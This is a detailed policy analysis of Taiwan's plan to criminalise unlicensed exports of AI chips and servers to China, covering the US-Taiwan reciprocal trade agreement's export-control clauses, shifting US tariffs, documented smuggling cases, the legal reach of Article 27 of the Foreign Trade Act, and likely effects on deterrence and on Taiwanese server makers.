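The United States agreed to limit its "reciprocal" tariff, which President Trump introduced in April 2025 at rates that vary by country, to a total of 15% on Taiwanese goods, including the ordinary duty. According to Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, the old rate was 20% on top of the ordinary duty. On a product with an ordinary duty of 4%, the total would therefore fall by nine percentage points, from 24% to 15%, rather than by five.

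Chips come under a different rule, Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds. The MOU lets Taiwanese chipmakers that build American factories import a limited quantity of chips without paying any such tariff. For example, a company building a factory that will process 10,000 wafers a month could import chips equivalent to 25,000 wafers a month without the tariff during the approved construction period, and 15,000 a month after the factory was finished.

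The Commerce Department's summary does not mention export controls. But the Office of the United States Trade Representative's February *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says the favorable treatment of chips under the January MOU takes into account Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" with the United States. The MOU was therefore about more than investment.

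### The export-control clauses of the ART

Most of the ART concerns ordinary trade. Taiwan would cut or remove 99% of its tariff barriers to American goods, accept cars built to American safety standards, and facilitate about $85 billion in purchases of American fuel, aircraft and power equipment by 2029. USTR's summary mentions closer cooperation on economic security but leaves out export controls, which the full text covers in a separate article.

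The table lists the parts of Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* that are relevant to the October plan. They bind only Taiwan.

| Paragraph | What Taiwan must do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Align with US export controls in force and make sure that nobody undermines them or "backfills" (supplies what the US has blocked) | Mandatory, but "align" has no definition |
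| 2 | Issue additional rules to prevent diversion of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and "advanced computing items" to "covered nations" | Mandatory, but Taiwan chooses the rules |
| 3 | Align its export control rules with American ones, particularly the FDPR on semiconductors | Mandatory, but again without a definition |
| 4 | Set up effective administrative and criminal enforcement against export control violations and smuggling | Mandatory, but with no minimum penalty |
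| 5 | Begin legal reforms to allow catch-all controls on wider national security grounds, and to control intangible technology | Taiwan must begin the reforms; the text sets no date for finishing them |
| 6 | Consult the US about restricting dealings between Taiwanese nationals and parties on the US Entity List and US sanctions lists | A duty to cooperate and consult, with restrictions as the aim |

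The article uses the term "covered nations" instead of naming China. The term comes from an American law on military purchases of magnets and certain metals, which defines covered nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The article also doesn't name AI chips or AI servers, but "advanced semiconductors" and "advanced computing items" clearly describe them.

Paragraph 4 comes closest to requiring the planned offense. Article 27 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act already makes some unauthorized exports a crime, so Taiwan could argue that it complies, but that argument would be weak for AI servers, which Article 27 does not yet cover. Even so, the ART does not require a five-year prison term or criminal penalties for every violation. Taiwan could have tried to meet paragraph 2 with stricter customer checks and a longer Entity list.

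Taiwan had already agreed in paragraph 3 to align with the FDPR, nine months before Chuang reported the alignment in November.

Paragraph 5 would go beyond the October plan. Taiwan's existing catch-all control is limited to weapons of mass destruction. A national security version could apply to a server just below the performance threshold if the buyer was a Chinese military laboratory. Controls on intangible technology would cover transfers such as chip designs an engineer emails. These changes may need new legislation, which could be another reason Kung discussed amending laws in June.

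Taiwan described its commitments in milder terms. TIPLO's *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*, a law firm's bulletin, says Taiwan would "continue to refine" its export controls and investment reviews, and mentions the danger of diversion for weapons of mass destruction. The agreement covers much more than those weapons, and Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) also concludes that it goes further than Taiwan's existing controls.

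### What "align" could require

The ART does not specify whether Taiwan must follow later changes to American controls. It defines "existing" as in effect on the day the agreement enters into force, but paragraph 1 refers to American controls "in force." The drafters could have used "existing" if they had meant only the controls in effect on that day. This supports the view that Taiwan must follow later changes, but it is weak evidence for such a large duty.

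Kung said that "some" Taiwanese measures would correspond to American ones, which is looser than either reading. Kung may have been describing only the first step, or the ministry may have settled on a narrow interpretation.

The American rules Taiwan would be aligning with are not always clear. According to Yee, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pressed BIS in August to make clear that a rule on chip factories' customer checks was still in force. BIS had adopted the rule in January 2025, after chips made by TSMC ended up with Huawei. If a senior member of Congress needs BIS to confirm whether a rule that directly affects TSMC is still in force, Taiwanese officials will have trouble copying American controls from the published text alone.

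### The other security commitments

Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of a foreign product for security reasons and notifies Taiwan, Taiwan must adopt measures with an equivalent effect, subject to its own law and to agreement on which territories the measures cover. Article 5.3 requires Taiwan to review inbound and outbound investments for security risks.

Taiwan also agreed to phase out technology from "countries of concern" in its phone networks, data centers, undersea cables and port cranes. It may not enter scientific partnerships with those countries' authorities, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The agreement uses softer wording on defense, where Taiwan "resolves" to raise annual spending above 3% of its economic output, a target it had already announced.

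Under two clauses, the United States may terminate the ART and bring back the reciprocal tariff if Taiwan signs a new free trade agreement or a digital trade agreement with a covered nation. No such clause applies specifically to a failure to control chips.

### What happens if Taiwan does not comply

The ART has no court or arbitration panel and sets no fines. If the United States believes Taiwan has broken a commitment, Article 7.4 lets it review the agreement and take action under American law. The United States must seek consultations before acting, but only "when practicable." Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice, without giving a reason.

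The agreement's security section sets no deadlines, although elsewhere the agreement gives Taiwan six months to accept American approvals of medical devices and five years to change its rules on labor unions. The ministry could therefore spend another year reviewing its chip controls after the agreement enters into force without missing a deadline.

Article 5.4 puts stronger pressure on Taiwan. The United States "will take into account" how well Taiwan has carried out the security section when it considers favorable treatment, including tariff exceptions. It may also consider Taiwan's cooperation when it administers its own export controls. Taiwan's government says that semiconductors, computers, communications equipment and related products make up more than 70% of its exports to the United States, and the Section 232 terms for these goods matter far more to Taiwan than the 15% rate, which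 applies to a little over 20% of exports.

Taiwan's duty-free quota and list of exemptions were still unsettled in June. On June 12, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that Taiwan wanted to settle both before any new American chip tariff took effect (中央社, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026). Cheng said that until they were settled, the later the tariff came, the better.

### Why the agreement is not in force

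The ART takes effect the day after both sides have notified each other that they have completed their internal procedures, which in Taiwan include a review by the legislature.

On November 26 Cheng said the government would send the ART and the MOU to the legislature together once the United States had finished its latest tariff investigation and confirmed the 15% rate. Cheng added that the timing would depend on Washington, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. As of that date, therefore, the legislature had neither approved nor rejected the agreement, and Article 5.2 was not yet binding.

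Approval is not certain, because the governing DPP lacks a majority. *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告* (應, 2026) reports that in November the two main opposition parties urged the government to handle the American investigation carefully and prepare a response, while the DPP expected the 15% rate to hold. The opposition's appeals stopped short of threatening to vote the deal down. Academics quoted by the Liberty Times in June warned that a rejection could lead to higher tariffs, since the law behind the investigation sets no maximum rate.

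The plan for AI servers does not depend on that vote, because the ministry can issue a notice even if the ART never takes effect.

### How the tariff bargain changed

Soon after the two sides signed the ART, the US Supreme Court ruled that the reciprocal tariffs had no legal basis. The Trump administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. In March it opened investigations into forced labor and excess manufacturing capacity.

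The forced-labor investigation led to a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods from July 24. On November 25, USTR proposed replacing it with a 15% tariff in the excess-capacity case. 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026) reports that USTR will take public comments until January 5, 2027, and begin hearings on January 25. If USTR is dissatisfied with its consultations with Taiwan and the related commitments, it may consider a 25% tariff on all Taiwanese products. Taiwan's government said it was confident that the rate would stay at 15%.

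The table shows how each rate applies to a product that has an ordinary duty of 4%, is not on an exemption list, and is not subject to a Section 232 tariff. It leaves out the temporary global tariff that applied before July.

| Stage | US rate | Total tariff on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 20% plus the ordinary duty | 24% |
| Promised in the ART | 15%, or the ordinary duty if higher | 15% |
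| Since July 24, 2026 | 10%, without adding the ordinary duty | 10% |
| Proposed in November 2026 | 15%, without adding the ordinary duty | 15% |
| USTR's fallback | 25%, less existing Section 301 tariffs | 25%, or 29% if the ordinary duty is added |

Taiwanese exporters of these goods therefore pay less today than the deal promised, and their rate will probably rise to the promised level. Taiwan hopes to protect itself against something worse. The proposed rate would also match those for Japan, South Korea and the European Union, while Vietnam faces 35% plus ordinary duties, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼？*.

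The court's ruling did not affect the MOU or Section 232 tariffs. Since May, the United States has phased in the promised relief for goods such as car parts and wood products. It has not yet proposed the broader chip tariff for which Taiwan negotiated its quota. The 25% tariff that Trump imposed in January covers a narrower group of advanced chips.

However, the ruling left a gap in the ART. The American promise in Annex 1 limits the tariff that Trump imposed under an executive order of April 2, 2025, and that tariff no longer exists. Read literally, the annex does not limit a Section 301 tariff, and Article 7.4 expressly allows new tariffs against unfair trade practices. Taiwanese officials say the two sides do not need to sign the agreement again. But Taiwan now relies more on American goodwill than on the text to keep the 15% rate, which gives it a reason to keep its own promises early.

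### Whether the deal caused the October plan

Kung attributed the plan to Taiwan's commitments in the ART. That statement is the most direct evidence available that the agreement led to the plan, and the ministry cited the agreement again in December. Kung also had other reasons to stress the deal. USTR was still deciding on Taiwan's tariff, so it was useful to show Washington that Taiwan was keeping its commitments. Domestic companies might also accept a new restriction more readily if it came in exchange for lower tariffs.

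The ART calls for new rules on advanced computing items and for criminal enforcement, and the plan would supply both. Taiwan had earlier been moving more slowly. Press reports on the 18 additions that the ministry proposed in November 2025, three months before the signing, did not mention AI servers.

The timing also suggests a link between the export controls and the trade talks. Bloomberg's sources said in June that the controls were part of trade negotiations with Washington, and Cheng spoke about the chip quota three days after that report. On June 11, Deputy Economic Affairs Minister Ho Chin-tsang said Taiwan would consult closely with the United States to work toward shared export control goals (Lai, *Taiwan to Tighten Chip Exports to China?*, 2026). Taiwan had also just acted on another ART commitment. On June 4, after the United States proposed a tariff over forced labor, the cabinet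 announced a system to restrict imports made with it (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to restrict forced labor-linked imports after U.S. tariff proposal*, 2026).

The ART was not in force, so Taiwan had no legal duty to act in either case. The government has moved more slowly on cars. Kung said in November that tariff-free imports of American models would have to wait until the ART took effect and Taiwan had amended its tariff law. One reason for the difference is that the ministry can change its export control list without the legislature. Still, American pressure during the talks seems to have mattered more than the agreement's legal force.

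Other explanations for the plan involve events before the deal. In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, President Lai Ching-te promised to address American concerns about export controls. The idea of closer alignment is therefore older than the ART, but Lai was responding to tariffs, so his pledge is poor evidence that the plan had a cause independent of trade pressure.

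Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its Entity list two months later. An analysis in The Diplomat (2025) found that the listing did not radically expand what American rules already required of companies like TSMC. But the listing shows that Taiwan was moving toward the American position well before it signed the trade agreement.

Taiwan has also used chip controls for its own purposes. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on shipments to South Africa, which had been trying to weaken its ties with Taipei. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Weaponizes Chip Sector to Deter China on World Stage* (2025) calls these Taiwan's first unilateral chip controls on a country. Taipei was clearly willing to restrict chip exports without an American request, but a dispute over diplomatic status does little to explain why it would restrict AI servers to China. It had left those servers outside the criminal provision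 for years after Washington began controlling advanced chips in 2022.

Taiwan agreed to criminal enforcement three months before the first detentions in the Keelung smuggling case, so that case cannot explain the commitment. The smuggling cases are still a more serious rival explanation for the plan, because the first detentions came less than three weeks before Bloomberg's June report and legislators then pressed Kung for tighter rules.

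The trade talks are therefore probably the main reason Taiwan decided to bring its chip controls closer to American ones. The Keelung case probably made the change more urgent and gave the government a domestic argument for it. The case may also explain why Taiwan chose a criminal offense specifically for AI servers, which the ART encourages but does not specify. It is harder to say whether Taiwan would have created the offense without the deal. DPP legislators were pushing for one anyway, but before the negotiations the ministry had shown little sign of wanting it.

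## Which smuggling the offence would reach, and whether it would deter

If the ministry lists AI chips and AI servers for China, Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act will cover anyone who knowingly ships them there from Taiwan without a permit, even through another country. It will not cover most hardware that foreign buyers resell after it has left Taiwan, or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The threat of prison would probably deter employees of Taiwanese companies more than the organizers of smuggling rings, who have more to gain and may live outside Taiwan.

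### Seven test cases

The table assumes that the ministry makes China, including Hong Kong and Macau, a restricted region for both AI chips and AI servers, and that nobody has a Taiwanese permit.

| Case | Would Article 27 apply? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale to China | Yes | Whether the product is on the list |
| Sale to a third country with a false end user | Yes, to anyone who knew the goods were going on to China | What the exporter knew when the goods left Taiwan |
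| Honest sale abroad, with a later resale to China | No | When the plan to resell began |
| Sale inside Taiwan to a reseller | Not to the sale itself | Whether the reseller exports the goods, and what the seller knew |
| Goods in transit through a Taiwanese port | Probably not, but the ministry could confiscate them | Whether a court would treat transit as exporting |
| Loose chips or parts | Yes for listed chips, no for unlisted parts | The wording of the list |
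| Computing power rented from a data center abroad | No | Nothing, since no goods go to China |

### Direct sales and false destinations

A trader who ships a B300 server from Kaohsiung to Shanghai under an accurate customs declaration has already documented the destination, so the defense could argue only about the product or what the trader knew. In the Gigaipc case, which concerned computers sold to Iran, the High Court accepted that a sales manager had not known at first that the goods were controlled. Few judges would believe that about a B300, but the argument would be stronger for a chip close to the performance threshold. Nobody can tell which chips those are until the ministry publishes a figure.

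Smuggling through Hong Kong could also be hard to punish. If the new notice leaves Hong Kong out, a sale to a buyer there will be a crime only if prosecutors can show that the servers were meant for the mainland.

A trader might instead send the same server to a company in Jakarta that has promised to use it there but plans to ship it to China. If the trader knows about the plan, Article 27 applies, because the High Court looks at the goods' real destination, not the first port they reach. Messages, delivery instructions or payments from a Chinese company could prove that knowledge. If the Jakarta company deceived the trader, the trader has committed no crime. The company's managers might have committed one, since Taiwanese law can treat a person who uses an innocent exporter as the offender, but prosecutors would have to get them into a Taiwanese court.

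Exporters cannot safely avoid asking questions, though. The ministry's 2022 notice on SHTC lists warning signs that a deal may be connected with weapons development:

- The buyer will not name the end user, or has almost no business history.
- The product does not suit the buyer's business.
- The price or payment terms are unusual.
- A freight company is the final recipient, or the delivery address changes at the last minute.

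Under the notice, any one of these signs makes unlisted goods count as SHTC, so exporting them requires a permit. A prosecutor in an AI server case could cite the same signs as evidence that an exporter foresaw the diversion and accepted it, which counts as intent.

The first sign in the notice is a buyer on Taiwan's Entity list. That supports the stricter reading of the list, under which exporters need a permit to send a listed company anything. The ministry has been naming more buyers outside China. According to 中央社訊息平台's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*, a trade administration press release, the June 2026 update added 265 names and removed 13, bringing the total to more than 11,480. The additions included buyers in Turkey, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. But sending one of them a server without a permit would be a crime only if the server was going on to China.

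### Hardware that changes hands later

A data center in Bangkok buys 100 AI servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and installs them. A year later it runs short of money and sells them to a company in Shenzhen. The manufacturer has done nothing wrong, and the data center has exported the servers from Thailand, where Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act does not apply.

The result would be the same even if a Taiwanese citizen ran the data center. Article 7 of Taiwan's Criminal Code generally covers citizens' crimes abroad only when the minimum sentence is at least three years, and Article 27 sets no such minimum. American controls, by contrast, apply to the hardware wherever it goes, so the data center would need a US license to send the servers to Shenzhen, no matter who had sold them.

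The third-country clause in the DPP's bill could make it easier to prosecute exporters who use a foreign middleman. To cover the data center in Bangkok, the clause would also have to apply to acts committed outside Taiwan, and Taiwanese investigators would still need Thailand's help.

A company in Taipei that delivers 20 servers to a local reseller has not exported anything, but its managers could be guilty of helping with the crime if they know the reseller will ship the servers to China and the reseller does so. If customs officers stop the shipment first, that charge probably fails too, because no crime would have been completed.

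### Transit, parts and rented computing power

The 2022 notice applied Article 13's rule on goods in transit to everything on the ministry's export control lists and to unlisted goods with a possible weapons use. If the ministry has kept that definition, the transit rule would cover AI servers once they were on one of the lists and China was a restricted region for them.

Prison would still be unlikely, because Article 27 punishes people who export or import goods, while Article 27-2 deals with unauthorized transit separately by letting the ministry confiscate the cargo. A prosecutor could argue that moving a server from one ship to another in Kaohsiung counts as export, but the Act's separate treatment of transit weakens that argument. Confiscation is a serious penalty, since a single AI server can be worth several times the Act's maximum fine.

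Whether the offence covers loose chips depends on what the ministry lists. If it listed only complete servers, a smuggler could ship the chips separately and have someone in China put them into a new machine. Kung said the plan would cover both, which would close that gap. A circuit board carrying eight B300s should also count, although the notice ought to make this explicit. Ordinary parts such as cases, fans and power supplies would stay outside the offence unless the ministry listed them too. Memory is a harder case because AI chips need a special fast kind that also has other uses.

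Rented computing power falls outside Article 27. The Act defines foreign trade as exporting and importing goods and "other activities related to them," in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' English text. A Chinese company that logs in to a data center in Malaysia, or even in Taiwan, receives the results of calculations, not goods. If a Taiwanese manufacturer supplied servers to a Malaysian data center knowing that the center's main customer was Chinese, the export would still be to Malaysia. The United States began restricting such sales in November, but Taiwan would need new legislation to do the same.

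### The Legal Affairs Bureau's proposals

Several of these gaps exist because the law applies only when goods are exported. In July 2026 the legislature's Legal Affairs Bureau responded to the Keelung seizure by calling for controls that would apply before a transaction, to block shipments through third countries, 台灣大紀元 reported. That would go further than the ministry's plan, which would change the penalty for an unauthorized export but not when officials first look at a deal.

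Such a system could have helped in the Keelung case. An official who visited the data center before the sale might have noticed that it could not run 130 AI servers, which prosecutors say the defendants hid.

The ministry may already have the power to check more export deals in advance. Article 13 lets it write rules on declaring end users and on investigating where goods go and how buyers use them. For example, it could require exporters of AI servers to have a buyer's site inspected before they sign a contract. Article 13 is about exports and imports, so checking sales within Taiwan would probably require an amendment, at least for servers made in Taiwan.

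Earlier checks would do little about the data center in Bangkok, which was an honest buyer with a suitable building when it ordered the servers. To catch a later resale, someone would have to go back and count the machines. Taiwanese officials cannot do this abroad without permission, so they would need other governments' cooperation. At the legislature's November hearing, Hsueh Ching-wen, who teaches international trade at National Chengchi University, suggested technical cooperation with other countries and saw no need for a formal international agreement, PTS reported. That seems sensible for a government with few diplomatic allies. Japanese customs officers, for example, could confirm without a treaty that a shipment had reached its declared buyer.

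### What deterrence would require

People who expect the new offence to reduce smuggling assume that smugglers operate in Taiwan, that the authorities are likely to catch them, that the risk of prison outweighs the profit, and that the trade would not move elsewhere. The evidence is good for the first assumption and mixed for the other three.

### How much smuggling involves Taiwan

Estimates of how much AI hardware smugglers send to China have very wide ranges. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" for the whole period through 2025.

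An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a count of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that researchers divide a chip's top speed in 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The measure excludes memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

| | CNAS, June 2025 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
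| Period | 2024 | Through the end of 2025 |
| Median | 140,000 chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Range | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence) |
| Starting point | Known smuggling cases, extrapolated with a probability model | Diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting |
| Importance to China | 1% to 40% of the training capacity it acquired that year, median 10% | About a third of its total computing power |

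The two medians cover different periods and use different units, so they do not show that smuggling more than quadrupled in a year. They are also not fully independent, because both research groups started from cases that were already known.

Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is about the low end of its estimated range. The low estimate would be right only if almost all smuggling had left a public trace. Smugglers try to hide what they do, so the true number is probably much higher.

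None of these figures is an estimate for Taiwan. In one sense nearly all the hardware comes from there, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. But Article 27 would apply only to hardware that leaves Taiwan when someone involved already knows it is going to China. It would not apply to a chip that TSMC makes for an American customer and that a trader in Singapore diverts two years later.

Keelung, the best-documented Taiwanese case, is small by comparison. If each of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China held eight B300s, together they provided about 1,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

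An American case suggests that more may be passing through Taiwan. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people connected with Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors say the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia. If that is right, the servers that this one operation moved through Taiwan were worth at least 24 times as much as the Keelung sales.

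Article 27 could have covered those shipments if somebody in Taiwan had sent them onward knowing they would end up in China. One of the three defendants worked at Super Micro's Taiwan office and was a fugitive when the indictment became public. A Taiwanese export offence would be most useful against such a suspect, whom American prosecutors may never be able to arrest.

### How often the authorities catch smugglers

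Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. The enforcement record so far would do little to deter an experienced smuggler. In the Keelung case, 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached their buyers, and the investigation began with an unrelated drug inquiry.

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several larger cases. The table shows where each case stood when the authorities announced the charges or plea.

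| Place | Alleged or admitted conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sending at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers to China through Southeast Asia | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Texas | Exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas by a company and its owner, October 2025 |
| Florida | Sending 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
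| Singapore | Lying to suppliers about who would use servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges against three men, February 2025 |

The charges in Singapore resemble those in Keelung. Prosecutors accused the men of deceiving the companies that sold them the servers, not of breaking an export control. Singapore's government said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it did not know whether they had stayed there.

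Malaysia's best-known response was a new rule rather than a prosecution. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has had to get a permit and notify the authorities 30 days in advance. The rule is close to what Taiwan is planning, and Malaysia introduced it more than a year before Kung's interview.

The goods in the four cases were worth about $1.1 billion in total. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate is worth about $16.5 billion, so the four cases would make up roughly 6% of it. Across Epoch AI's range, the share would be between 3% and 15%. This comparison is rough because there have been other prosecutions, the Singapore servers may not have gone to China, and the totals mix chip prices with whole-server prices. Still, it suggests that most smuggled hardware has not led to a criminal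 charge.

The new offense would help customs officers with direct shipments, since they could hold any listed server bound for China without a permit. It would help less when the declared destination is false, as it was in most of the known cases. Inspections can also fail. In the New York case, prosecutors say the defendants used dummy servers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still in place. Taiwan would need better information about buyers to find such schemes, and the ministry has not announced any new customs officers or investigators to go with the plan.

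### Whether the risk of prison outweighs the profit

A simple calculation shows why the same law can frighten one person and not another. Let G be the amount a smuggler expects to gain from a deal, and let L be the cost of a conviction on top of losing that gain. Someone who thinks only about gains and losses will go ahead if the chance of conviction is lower than

G ÷ (G + L)

If a convicted smuggler pays the maximum fine of NT$3 million and spends two years in prison, and would have paid NT$5 million to avoid each of those years, L is NT$13 million.

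| Person | Gain (G) | Smuggling pays if the chance of conviction is below |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | NT$50 million | 79% |
| Middleman | NT$5 million | 28% |
| Employee who helps with the paperwork | NT$1 million | 7% |

The gains and the value of a year in prison are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. A fairly small risk of conviction is enough to deter the employee, while the organizer must be almost certain of conviction before the deal stops being worthwhile. The calculation assumes the court can confiscate the gain. If the organizer has moved the NT$50 million out of its reach, the deal is still worthwhile even when conviction is certain.

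But a smuggling operation also needs employees and middlemen. Prosecutors say the Keelung sale depended on employees of Nvidia, Super Micro and a data center company. If people in such jobs refuse to take part, the organizer has to pay them more or find another way to get the servers. The offense could make smuggling harder even if it doesn't deter the organizer.

The plan would have less effect in cases where defendants already risk prison. The Keelung defendants face up to five years for breach of trust, the same maximum as under Article 27. For people like them, the plan would mainly make conviction more likely by giving prosecutors another charge, as Tom's Hardware suggested when it reported Kung's remarks. It would have more effect on traders who ship servers to China openly with accurate documents, because they do not risk prison now.

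A long prison sentence may not deter much smuggling. The maximum term under American law is four times Taiwan's, yet Epoch AI's figures suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale. There might have been even more without the threat of prison. Many of the people involved were outside the United States and may have thought that American prosecutors could never reach them. A Taiwanese offence could therefore do more to deter people who live in Taiwan, even with a shorter sentence.

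### Whether the trade would move elsewhere

Smugglers already have alternatives to Taiwan. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with exporters hiding the destination from Malaysian officials, then declaring the servers normally in China, where American controls do not apply.

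Part of the gap may have a legal explanation. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knows of. If a company legally sold Malaysian-made servers to a buyer in Hong Kong, who then sent them to the mainland, China could count them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia counted them as exports to Hong Kong. But $3.2 billion is a large sum to explain this way, and the gap is consistent with the Florida and Singapore cases, which both involved Malaysia.

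A smuggler who buys servers in Malaysia, or from an American dealer, has no reason to worry about Taiwanese law. The new offense would push some buyers toward such sources, but these have also become less convenient, because Malaysia has its permit rule and the American license requirements of November cover much of Southeast Asia. If Taiwan had acted alone, most of the trade might have gone around it. With several governments tightening their rules at about the same time, a smuggler has fewer easy places to go, and each extra stop adds freight costs, delays and another person who might talk to the police.

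Smuggling that depends on Taiwanese distributors and sales staff would be harder to relocate than smuggling by traders who buy hardware wherever they can find it, because people with inside knowledge are harder to move than servers. A sales manager in New Taipei who can get an order approved, for example, cannot do the same from Kuala Lumpur.

Some Chinese buyers might switch to legal or semi-legal sources. They can rent computing power abroad within the new American limits, buy Chinese chips, or wait to see whether Nvidia resumes its licensed sales. For Washington, a buyer who settles for a slower licensed chip instead of a smuggled B300 is a partial success. Taiwan's government mainly wants to keep Taiwan from being the loophole, so it could still see progress if smuggling moved from Keelung to another country's port.

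Prices in China would be a better measure of deterrence than seizures, which could rise because of either more smuggling or better policing. If the offence made smuggling through Taiwan riskier and smugglers could not easily switch routes, the gap between what they charge for a server in China and its price elsewhere would widen. If the gap stayed the same after the listing, they had probably found another route.

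## What the plan means for Taiwanese server makers

Taiwanese server makers would probably lose little lawful business in China under the plan, because US rules already block most sales of AI servers from Taiwan to Chinese buyers. The larger cost would be checking customers in other countries. Several companies have held back orders since November, reportedly because of American rules rather than Taiwan's plan.

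### Who chooses the buyer and who exports

TrendForce lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec among the companies that assemble Nvidia and AMD servers. They build mainly for American cloud companies and for brands such as Dell. These customers decide what goes into the servers and where to send them. An assembler that delivers 2,000 servers to a cloud company's own data center in Texas knows the end user before it starts work.

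Brands such as Gigabyte, Asus and ASRock Rack sell servers under their own names and have to find buyers themselves. *Pegatron unit ASRock Rack wins order to supply 587 GPU servers* (Jing, 2026) describes an order from Datasection, a Japanese company, for servers with Nvidia's B200 chip. Datasection planned to install them near Bangkok for American companies to use. ASRock Rack therefore had a buyer, a site and users to check in three different countries.

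A manufacturer that sells through distributors and resellers may never meet the final customer. In 2024 Reuters found that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers, in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. It could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the US tightened its rules.

The exporter faces the most direct risk under Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, the provision that carries the prison term. The table shows the usual arrangement, but contracts vary.

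| Company | Who chooses the buyer | Who usually exports | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract assembler | The cloud company or brand that placed the order | The assembler | A customer asks for delivery to an unfamiliar address |
| Brand selling directly | The brand's sales staff | The brand | The buyer lies about the end user |
| Distributor | The distributor, often with the brand's approval | The distributor, if it sells abroad | A local reseller exports the servers |
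| Reseller or trading company | The reseller | The reseller | The reseller knows the servers are going to China |

A customs broker often files the declaration, but the exporter remains responsible for what it tells the broker. Some contracts let the buyer collect the goods at the factory and arrange the export. A server maker that agrees to this may avoid being the exporter, but it loses control over where the servers go. Its staff could still be guilty of aiding the crime if they knew the servers were going to China.

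Nvidia also has a say in who can buy the servers. In July, *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) described a new internal list meant to stop diversion, citing a report based on three unnamed people. The same month, DIGITIMES's *美超微狂出包、走私中國頻傳 NVIDIA出貨設14道關卡嚴審* (2026) reported that Nvidia required shipments to pass 14 checks. These checks help server makers but would not replace a Taiwanese permit. Flying Tiger, the company at the center of the Keelung smuggling case, was on an approved list when it ordered its 130 servers.

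### How much trade with China is at stake

Trade statistics give only a rough idea of how many AI servers Taiwan sells to each country, because international customs codes group them with other computers. Export orders are an even less precise measure. Chuang (2026) reported in *Taiwan export orders hit record* that AI servers had helped push orders toward $1 trillion for the year, but that total includes goods that Taiwanese companies make abroad. Article 27 would not cover a server that goes to China from a factory in Thailand.

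The overseas share is growing. *AI server supply chain expansion accelerates across Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026) reports that suppliers are rapidly adding capacity in Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam.

The available figures by destination cover much more than servers:

- **Southeast Asia:** Taiwan exported $18.46 billion of goods to the ASEAN countries in October 2026, 83.8% more than a year earlier, according to 品傳媒's *黃仁勳風暴燒到東南亞！美晶片出口新規11/19上路 台系伺服器廠暫停出貨、三件事要注意* (2026). That is an increase of about $8.4 billion. AI hardware probably accounts for much of it, but the figure includes everything Taiwan sells there.
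- **China:** Chips and parts for computers and communications equipment make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, reports the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. China and Hong Kong have been taking a smaller share of Taiwan's total exports.
- **United States:** Taiwan's exports are increasingly concentrated there, according to the same report, and consist mainly of chips.

The plan would prevent an otherwise lawful sale to China only if the United States would allow the sale and Taiwan would not. It would therefore prevent almost no lawful sales of B300 servers, or of H200 servers shipped directly from Taiwan, because BIS would almost certainly refuse a license for either.

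American rules still allow sales of some weaker chips and servers to China. Taiwanese makers would lose this business only if the ministry set a lower threshold than Washington or refused permits for sales that Washington allows.

The definition of an "advanced chip" could affect Taiwan's trade with China far more than the treatment of complete servers. A threshold based on AI performance would exclude most phone processors and memory chips. If the ministry instead listed every chip made with a modern manufacturing process, the controls would cover much more trade. Nothing Kung has said suggests he wants the broader list.

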